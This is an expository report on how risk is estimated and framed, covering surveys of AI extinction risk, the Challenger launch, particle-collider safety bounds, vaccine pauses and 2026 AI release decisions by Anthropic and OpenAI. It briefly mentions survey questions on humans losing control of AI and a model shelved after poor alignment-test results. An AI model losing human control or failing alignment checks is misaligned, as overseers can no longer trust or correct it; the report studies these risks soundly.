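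Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and he put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. Researchers can test response formats on risks like this because death records show the true rate, but they have no such check for extinction. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knew how much their estimates would change.

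### Which catastrophe, and by when

Changing the question can also change the event people are estimating. In the tournament, experts thought extinction by 2100 was six times as likely as superforecasters did. For a disaster that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' estimate was only about twice as high, at 20 percent compared with the superforecasters' 9 percent.

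The institute later brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent, a 250-fold difference. The institute then asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of outcomes, including AI halving the human population and greatly reducing human wellbeing. The concerned group said 40 percent and the sceptics said 30 percent. Karger concluded that much of their disagreement was about timing.

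These are different questions, so a person can answer them differently without being inconsistent. But quoting only one of the results could make the two groups look either deeply divided or close to agreement.

### Three questions for AI researchers

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the exact questions from the best-known surveys of AI researchers, which the research organisation ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at one of six leading venues. Each respondent received one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but differed in the cause and the time limit.

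| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% |

Every respondent also divided 100 percent probability among possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad", for which the survey gave human extinction as an example, was 5 percent.

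The 10 percent median is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, and one way can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming the cause may have brought to mind a danger that the general question left vague. Some researchers may also have misread the question as being about what would happen *if* humans lost control.

But the jump from 5 to 10 percent probably exaggerates the change in opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2023 survey, reports that 38 to 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. People favour round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small change takes the share answering 10 percent or more past half.

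Wording had a much larger effect on the researchers' forecasts of automation. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The same chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* came only in 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

AI Impacts regards the 5 percent figure as robust because all four questions about very bad outcomes produced similar medians. That is reasonable evidence that these particular wordings didn't affect the answers. But respondents answered all four questions in percentages, so the similar medians can't rule out the effect that the Forecasting Research Institute found.

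The organisation has two main replies to that concern. The first is that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001 percent would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the institute's public sample gave a median of 5 percent for extinction from any cause, and people from that sample later gave 1 in 15 million. The second is that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those of the others, although they had had more time to notice how unlikely other disasters are. This reply is better, but people who think a lot about AI risk may do so because they already consider it likely.

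About 15 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and those worried about AI might have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts checked for this by looking only at respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. Their median was also 5 percent.

News coverage then left out the part of the question about severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines reporting that researchers saw a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The researchers had given one probability for either extinction or severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts accepts that nobody can tell from the answers how much of that probability was for extinction.

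### Probability, worry and policy

People can assign a high probability to a catastrophe without worrying much about it. Karger recalled that a journalist had asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and put the probability at perhaps 15 percent.

Surveys of researchers can appear to conflict when they measure different things. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they mostly were not concerned about it. A researcher could agree with that conclusion and still give extinction a 5 percent chance if she worries more about misinformation or surveillance.

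People may also have an opinion about a risk they would never have mentioned themselves. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked Americans and Dutch people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. They had no list to choose from, and only about 7 percent of the Americans and 11 percent of the Dutch named AI. An open question like this measures whether the risk comes to mind, which is what matters in the model of neglected risks.

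How much people worry about AI also depends on what they compare it with. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) notes that around 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. These findings are compatible because a person can be concerned about AI when considering it alone and still put it near the bottom of a list.

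Karger conjectured that people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold might still agree on a policy, such as making developers liable for harm. Rethink Priorities has used a survey design that could test this. In April 2023 it asked 2,444 American adults separate questions about the chance of extinction, a pause in some research, regulation, and their worry about AI. Because the same people answered every question, researchers can check how closely the answers correlate.

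*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who completed a survey before and after an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent, and 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Because so few people disagreed, the survey provides little evidence about whether a higher probability estimate leads to more support. Respondents could also call the risk a priority without committing to a particular law or its cost.

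The 70 percent is not comparable with the 5 percent from AI researchers. The Harvard question was about *unimpeded* AI development, so someone who expected governments to intervene could give a high answer there and a low one to AI Impacts. The audience had also chosen to attend the talk, and there was no comparison group of people who missed it.

The largest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show whether people whose estimates fell to 1 in 30 million also became less worried and less willing to support regulation. If they did, the response format would matter a great deal for policy. If their worry and policy views stayed the same, their estimates had little to do with either. Karger said that people's views about what to do might vary a lot with the format or not at all.

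### Messages about extinction and about jobs

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which descriptions of AI risk make people want to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which asked them to pick the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

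Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about concrete, everyday harms, but their own ranking only partly supports this advice. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern a catastrophe, did better than messages about inequality or mental health. The researchers think current fears about global security may have raised the weapons scores. The scores may also be higher because people can picture a weapon more easily than a superintelligent machine taking over.

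Three messages are also a small sample for judging a whole theme. One mental-health message, about a chatbot therapist that left someone doubting what was real, greatly lowered its theme's average. Without it, people picked the mental-health messages as best about as often as worst. Three different sentences about extinction might likewise have scored higher or lower.

This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, measures only relative preference. Some message has to come last even if all 18 would persuade people, and a message about extinction may look weak beside one about children but work well alone. To test how well each message works alone, researchers would need to show different groups one message each, show another group none, and compare what the groups believe, how much they worry and which policies they support. Trippenbach and colleagues measured none of these, nor whether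 anyone later signed a petition. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, and they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations of the result.

Their view that talk of extinction fails to engage the public was also based on low interest up to autumn 2025. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public post about the danger. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic followed as millions of people learned that AI researchers discuss a 10 or 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and lawmakers and investors began asking why companies were building the technology. The episode suggests that who delivers a warning, and what they give up to do so, may matter as much as its theme, though it is not a controlled test and attention may fade as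 it does after a flood.

### Officials and executives

Almost all of these respondents would lose nothing by answering 2 percent instead of 20. An executive deciding whether to release a model gives up revenue by withholding it and may be held responsible for the harm if it is released. These consequences might lead the executive to think harder about the probability than a survey respondent does, or to settle on the estimate that suits the company. Researchers can't tell which from the answers of students, members of the public or people who have published conference papers. If they surveyed executives, they would still have to consider that an executive's public estimate may be meant to influence regulators or investors.

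Policymakers may also make little use of such numbers. Karger said they would find it hard to rely on an unexplained figure from people recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who could explain how the harm might happen.

The usual survey question covers all future AI, whoever builds it. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the *marginal risk*, the risk that its own release adds to what would happen otherwise. If the overall chance of catastrophe is 5 percent with the release and 4.99 percent without it, the marginal risk is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The company could not work that out from a survey median of 5 percent, even if the median were perfectly accurate.

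## Case reports: a shuttle launch, particle colliders and vaccines

Unlike most survey respondents, NASA managers faced a real decision in 1986 about whether to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Physicists had to judge whether new particle colliders were safe, and in 2021 regulators had to decide what to do about vaccines linked to rare blood clots. Records of such decisions can show which facts and alternatives people discussed, but not what they would have decided if someone had presented the risk differently.

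### *Challenger*: what waiting would have meant

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and rubber is stiffer and slower to seal when cold.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight were calculated to have been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had blown past primary seals. The engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least that warm.

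In a paper on the engineers' role, Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) write that the engineers believed no shuttle should fly until someone had found and fixed the fault. They had argued for this in August 1985 and lost, so on the night before the launch they could only propose a minimum temperature. Roger Boisjoly was one of the engineers who opposed the launch.

People on the call also had different ideas of how long the launch would be delayed. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that Thiokol's staff had first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, later said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, saw the 53°F limit as a new rule for every launch, and told the Commission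 that under it NASA might have been unable to launch until April. A manager who thought the alternative to launching was months without a flight could reasonably accept more risk than one who thought it was a short delay.

### The flights without damage

The Commission found that managers had compared temperatures only for earlier flights with O-ring damage. Those seven flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, showed no obvious pattern. The Commission then added the flights without damage.

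| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

The full table of shuttle flights shows damage on all four cold flights but on only 15 percent of the warm ones. Someone who sees only the seven flights with damage finds four cold and three warm, which suggests temperature hardly matters. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

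All seven of those shuttles had returned safely despite the damage. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the earlier flights to estimate the probability of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13 percent or more at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and at about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F. The first estimate is uncertain because it extends a trend to more than 20 degrees below the temperature of any previous flight. But the two estimates suggest that the catastrophe the managers faced was not a rare one, and that waiting for warmer weather would have removed most of the risk.

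NASA's management had put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. The 24 flights before the Challenger accident could not support that figure, because 24 straight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 12 percent. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything," and argues that the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident.

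### Proving that the launch would fail

Boisjoly told the Commission that people on the call asked him to quantify his concern and that he could not. Someone also pointed out that hot gas had passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left far more soot and that it was blacker, but he had no other data.

The test results were mixed. Robison and colleagues describe an experiment in which Thiokol's engineers squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. Yet the seals had held when Thiokol fired whole rocket motors on the ground with O-rings at 47°F to 50°F. Mulloy also cited two tests with cold gas in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in an actual joint.

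Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, then asked Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and the company recommended launching. Its managers reasoned that a primary seal could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary seal would hold if the primary failed.

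Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night his team instead tried to prove that the motor would not work, and couldn't. If the probability of disaster was 13 percent, neither side could have proved its case, because the flight would probably have been safe but the risk was too high to show that it was. The decision therefore depended on which side had to provide the proof.

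Witnesses disagreed about how this happened. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said that Thiokol itself had asked for the break. Another Thiokol engineer remembered the call as being much like an ordinary review of whether a shuttle was ready to fly. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

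The demand for numerical evidence also favoured launching. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to respond to warnings of disaster, points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that such data are often missing in risk management, and that people then have to work with experts' imprecise judgments because doing nothing is also a choice.

### Charts, missing data or habit

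In *Visual Explanations*, the statistician Edward Tufte blamed the engineers' charts for the decision to launch the shuttle. He noted that none of the 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for all the earlier flights, and argued that nobody would have dared to launch with the right graph in front of them.

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn that graph. They knew the O-ring temperatures for only two shuttle flights, those at 53°F and 75°F. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures of the other flights, but he had not received them. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough, because when the coldest flight took off, the air had warmed to 64°F but the O-rings were still at 53°F. Robison and colleagues also say Tufte plotted the wrong kind of damage. His graph combined several kinds into one score, but the engineers were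 most worried about gas blowing past a seal that had not closed in time.

Boisjoly had a personal stake in this defence, but it does answer the charge that the engineers had the data and displayed them badly. The missing data may still have mattered. The Commission found that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link with temperature, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one.

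In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, so that by January 1986 the people involved could follow their usual procedures and still make a disastrous decision. The Commission's evidence fits much of this account. The designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. When erosion appeared, managers calculated how much a seal could lose and treated anything less as acceptable. At one point they predicted a maximum loss of 0.090 inches and relied on a test in which a seal had held with 0.095 inches missing. After a seal in a different joint lost 0.171 inches in April 1985, NASA formally restricted further launches, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

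Concern about temperature also disappeared from briefings as they moved up the organisation. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing for the next mission warned that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past the seals. For NASA's most senior review, staff cut it to a single page that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature.

These explanations are compatible, and we cannot tell from the record how much each one mattered. Tufte's claim about the better graph is a guess about how managers would have reacted to it. They might have noticed the pattern, or replied that every damaged shuttle had landed safely. A better graph shown on the call would also not have reached the four senior officials who told the Commission they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. One of them, the launch director, said he would not have launched if he had known about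 the 53°F limit, but he said so after the accident.

### Colliders: a small bound on a total loss

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people worried that it could destroy the Earth by creating a *strangelet*, a hypothetical particle of a different kind of matter. If strangelets could be negatively charged, one that lasted long enough might absorb ordinary atomic nuclei and grow until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible.

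Two groups of physicists, Busza and colleagues and Dar and colleagues, also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions for billions of years. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, the strangelets should have destroyed the Moon or turned stars into strange matter. Because the Moon still exists and stars do not seem to be disappearing this way, the physicists could calculate upper bounds on the risk. The bounds varied with the assumptions about how strangelets form and behave.

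In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied these bounds by a world population of six billion. The table applies his method to four of the bounds.

| Bound, for ten years of operation | Highest probability of disaster | Highest expected number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
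| Busza and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues had called their main bound safe and stringent. It is about equal to an American's annual chance of dying in a shark attack, a risk most people ignore. But if the collider destroyed the Earth, everyone would die together. Kent thought the government clearly would not have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people, the expected number of deaths at that bound. He argued that a risk equal to the bound would be at least as bad, because a cautious society should not prefer a gamble with everyone's life to the certain loss of 120 people.

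The figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound. Kent stresses that a bound only rules out larger risks, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. He proposes asking whether we would still go ahead with the experiment if we knew the risk was exactly as large as the bound. If not, the bound alone is not reassuring, although it might still be part of a wider argument that the experiment is safe.

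Some of the reassurances were also mathematically wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that their main bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, and if each carried a risk of 2 in 100 million, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63 percent. Busza and colleagues described the same bound as 100 million times lower than safety required. Kent pointed out that a risk 100 million times greater would probably destroy the Earth within five years.

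These errors show that physicists can calculate a bound carefully and still misjudge what it means for safety. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), which recounts Kent's criticism, cautions that the errors do not show that the collider was dangerous.

### How small a risk is small enough

To see what other safety rules would imply, Kent looked at British policy on nuclear waste. Regulators wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people until it was below one in a million per year. If we take five deaths as typical, a disaster that killed six billion people would have the same expected toll if its probability were about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a thousand trillion. Counting future generations could lower the limit to 10⁻²². None of the physicists' bounds came near either figure.

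Kent also considers several objections, including that his calculation leaves out the benefits of the research. He accepts that benefits might justify a risk, but the physicists had claimed the risk was negligible, and he replies that benefits cannot make it so. Another objection is that such strict limits could stop many ordinary activities. Kent answers that scientists could have lowered the bounds on the collider's risk considerably with more theoretical work and a cautious series of early experiments. This would have been a third option, besides running the collider at once or cancelling it.

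Others might compare the collider with natural dangers. Kent puts the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth at about 1 in 100 million per year, which is five times the yearly risk implied by the main bound. The comparison makes the collider look safer, but people cannot choose whether to face the asteroid risk, and the collider's risk would add to it.

Brookhaven went ahead with the experiments. After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed their reassuring remarks about the bounds and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, but they still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

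### The chance that the calculation is wrong

People later raised similar fears about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, including that it might create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for that disaster, though one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, said at a conference that the chance was below 10⁻⁴⁰.

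Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a risk estimate gives the probability of a disaster assuming the argument behind the estimate is sound. That argument might rest on a false theory, a poor model or a mistake in the calculation, so the estimate is not the overall probability of a disaster. They used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case.

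The standard rule for combining probabilities shows why this matters. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the calculated risk is 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a million. The first term is then about 10⁻⁴⁰ and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. The total is about one in a billion, or six expected deaths in a population of six billion. Reducing the calculated risk to 10⁻⁸⁰ would make no practical difference.

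A safety argument can be flawed even if the experiment is harmless, so it would be just as wrong to treat the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw as the chance of a disaster. If the probability of disaster given a flaw were 10⁻¹² instead of one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹⁵. The total depends almost entirely on the probability of a flaw and the probability of disaster given a flaw. The physicists' calculation provides neither, and people can estimate them only roughly.

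A second argument can help if it would not fail for the same reasons as the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But Kent warns that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about strangelets are not independent, because calculating a bound from the Moon or the stars also requires theory. He also identifies one way the astronomical evidence could mislead. If strangelets usually lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years, those made in a collider could still be catastrophic, while almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to have visible effects.

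Nobody can prove that a safety argument has no flaws, so critics could try to block almost any experiment by imagining a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses this objection, which philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, and argues that it is weak against warnings about AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That answer does not apply to colliders, where the probabilities are tiny and the dispute is about how far to trust them.

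### Vaccines and the illness they prevent

In April 2021, American health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. Only a few cases had been reported among millions of doses. They lifted the pause later that month and added a warning about the clots.

A count of clots per million doses measures a vaccine's harm but not the illness it prevents. In Britain, the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at Cambridge charted both for AstraZeneca's vaccine, which was also linked to rare clots. For each age group, the charts compared the expected number of serious clotting cases with the number of intensive-care admissions that vaccination would prevent at different infection rates. The balance favoured vaccination much more strongly for older people, who were at greater risk from the virus and had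 fewer clots. British advisers recommended that healthy adults under 30 have a different vaccine if one was available.

That condition matters because a chart of one vaccine's harms and benefits compares it with having no vaccine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vaccine causes one serious clot in every 100,000 young adults and prevents five intensive-care admissions when infection is common, or half an admission when it is rare. A second vaccine protects equally well without causing clots, but people would have to wait for it, and a quarter of those admissions would occur during the wait. For simplicity, we can count a clot and an admission as equally bad.

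| Choice | Serious cases per 100,000 when infection is common | When infection is rare |
|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 5 | 0.5 |
| First vaccine now | 1 | 1 |
| Second vaccine after a wait | 1.25 | 0.125 |

When infection is common, the first vaccine is the best choice, though only slightly better than waiting for the second. When infection is rare, waiting is best, and the first vaccine is worse than no vaccine. If the second vaccine were available immediately, it would be the best choice in both cases.

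Americans could already get two other vaccines in April 2021, so a pause did not have to leave them unprotected. The agencies also wanted doctors to learn how to recognise and treat the clots, because a common treatment for other clots could be dangerous in these patients. The agencies might therefore have recommended a pause even if they had not given too much weight to this rare harm.

The pause could also have put people off other COVID-19 vaccines, or reassured them that regulators were watching for problems. Comparing vaccination rates before and after the pause would not show its effect, because the most eager people had tended to get vaccinated first, so demand might have fallen anyway. Researchers would need to estimate what the rates would have been without the pause, for example from similar places where regulators let the same vaccine continue.

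## Case reports: releasing or withholding AI models

When regulators paused a vaccine in 2021, they could compare its rare blood clots with an illness whose victims they could count. Companies that build advanced AI models can't count victims of the catastrophes they worry about, and a rival may release a similar model whatever they decide. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models, and their rules and announcements record some of the comparisons behind those decisions.

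### One model, two baselines

A release's marginal risk depends on its baseline, the situation that would exist without the release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 0.1 percent when attackers have no powerful AI model, and that a company's new model would raise it to 0.6 percent. If a rival already sells a similar model, the chance is 0.59 percent even without the release, because most attackers can use the rival's model. As in the release example, the ordinary benefit is 10 and the harm from a disaster is 8,000, so releasing is worth 10 minus 8,000 times the marginal risk.

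| Situation without the release | Chance of disaster before | Chance after | Marginal risk (percentage points) | Value of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model | 0.10% | 0.60% | 0.50 | −30 |
| Rival's model on sale | 0.59% | 0.60% | 0.01 | 9.2 |

The model and the risk people face after its release are the same in both rows, but the model looks dangerous in the top row and almost harmless in the bottom one. The rows show two different situations rather than two descriptions of the same one, so someone who goes by expected value should withhold the model in the top row and release it in the bottom one. A company that releases a model because its rival has done so may therefore be calculating correctly. In the earlier calculation with a rival's system, by contrast, the difference in expected value stayed the same and only salience changed the choice.

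The baseline is much easier to dispute when the rival's release is only a forecast. If there is an even chance that the rival will release its model anyway, releasing adds an expected 0.255 percentage points of risk and is worth −10.4. The company should release only if it thinks the rival is at least 77 percent likely to do so. An executive who treats the rival's release as certain will calculate a value of 9.2 instead, and a memo can encourage this by describing only the case where the rival releases.

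Two companies can also create the baseline that each fears. Suppose neither has released its model yet, and both care about the full loss to society. Each prefers to release if the other releases and to withhold if the other withholds. If each expects the other to release, both will. Together, the two releases bring benefits of 20 and add 40 to the expected loss, even though each company correctly calculated that its own release would add almost nothing to the loss once the other had released.

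### When small additions accumulate

A company can also compare each new model with its previous one. Suppose ten releases each raise the yearly chance of disaster by 0.06 percentage points, taking it from 0.1 to 0.7 percent. A rule that allows any release adding less than 0.1 points would allow all ten, but would block a single release that added the full 0.6 points.

The series may still be worthwhile. If each release brings a new benefit of 10, the total benefit is 100 and the added expected loss is 48. But if each model mostly replaces the last one and adds a benefit of only 3, the total benefit is 30 and the series does more harm than good. Someone who weighed each release's benefit against its added risk would notice this at the first release, since 3 is less than 4.8, but someone who asked only whether the added risk was small would miss it.

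Imprecise tests make the problem worse. If evaluators cannot detect a difference of 0.06 points, they may report no meaningful increase for ten models in a row. A fixed baseline helps because evaluators compare the tenth model with the situation before the first one, and that difference is large enough to detect.

### Baselines in policy, from GPT-2 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated text, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then, two computer scientists had published their own copy of the full-sized model, so withholding the original no longer kept the technology from anyone.

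In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported on *open-weight* models, whose numerical parameters (weights) anyone can download. The agency explicitly assessed the risks these models added to those from closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models at the time and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so each open release remains part of the baseline for later decisions.

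Current company rules combine fixed and moving baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, a rival's later release can't make a model look harmless. In AI research, the baseline is how OpenAI's own researchers worked in 2024.

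The baseline can change when OpenAI decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A separate provision, headed "Marginal risk", applies when a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements, provided it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

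A written rule therefore makes these decisions depend on the choice set, whether or not anyone at the company finds the rival's model especially alarming. The rule's conditions limit this effect but still allow large reductions in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attackers and a rival's stop 60. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 70 and still be more protective. This would add little risk if every attacker could use the rival's model just as well, but attackers who could use only OpenAI's model would succeed 30 times as often. The framework also gives no number for a "meaningful" increase, so several small adjustments could each pass.

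The provision drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2025) reported objections to the sentence "we may adjust our requirements" in OpenAI's announcement of the framework. OpenAI listed the conditions for doing so right after that sentence, so quoting it alone makes the rule sound much looser.

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the rules, so the present one may not last. But when OpenAI announced its assessment of a new model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it still linked to the April 2025 update.

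Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this change is that a pause by one careful company does little good if a less careful one overtakes it. But two evenly matched companies with the same rule would never pause, however dangerous their models became, and they are most likely to cut corners when competition is close.

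### A limit that ignores rivals

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to letting competition set the acceptable level of risk. They argue that AI companies have used a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards than the ones engineers developed for nuclear power during an actual arms race. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, the level of risk people accept in everyday life, but his design target was 1 per 100 million.

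Judging a risk against an absolute limit gives the same result whatever a rival does. Suppose the disaster in the table above would kill a million people in a world of eight billion. A 0.6 percent yearly chance of it then gives each person a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1.3 million. That is well below Starr's upper limit but 75 times his design target, whether the company's own share of the 0.6 percent is 0.5 or 0.01 percentage points.

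This doesn't settle what the company should do. If the rival's model is already on sale, withholding barely reduces the total risk, and releasing a safer model might lower it by drawing users away from the rival. The total is above the absolute limit, but someone with authority over both companies would have to enforce that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar point about who decides. Starr thinks that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and the public's representatives should decide which ones to accept.

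### Four models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had options besides releasing or withholding a model. The table shows what they did with four models. OpenAI released the fourth after shelving the third.

| Model | Decision | Main reason or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Access for selected partners only | Cyber capabilities too advanced for broad release |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Broad release, with the strongest cyber functions limited to testers | Critical cyber capabilities, but safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
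| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Release shelved | Poor results on alignment tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Released | Alignment results mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's |

*Alignment* here means how reliably a model acts as its developers intend.

On 7 April, Anthropic published a *system card* for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *The Deferral Trap*, an essay on AI governance, the company had concluded that broad release would not be responsible. Instead, it gave the model to a group of technology partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead before less responsible developers had the same capabilities. Anthropic therefore expected the baseline risk to rise, but it used that forecast to justify limited access, while another company might have used it to justify full release.

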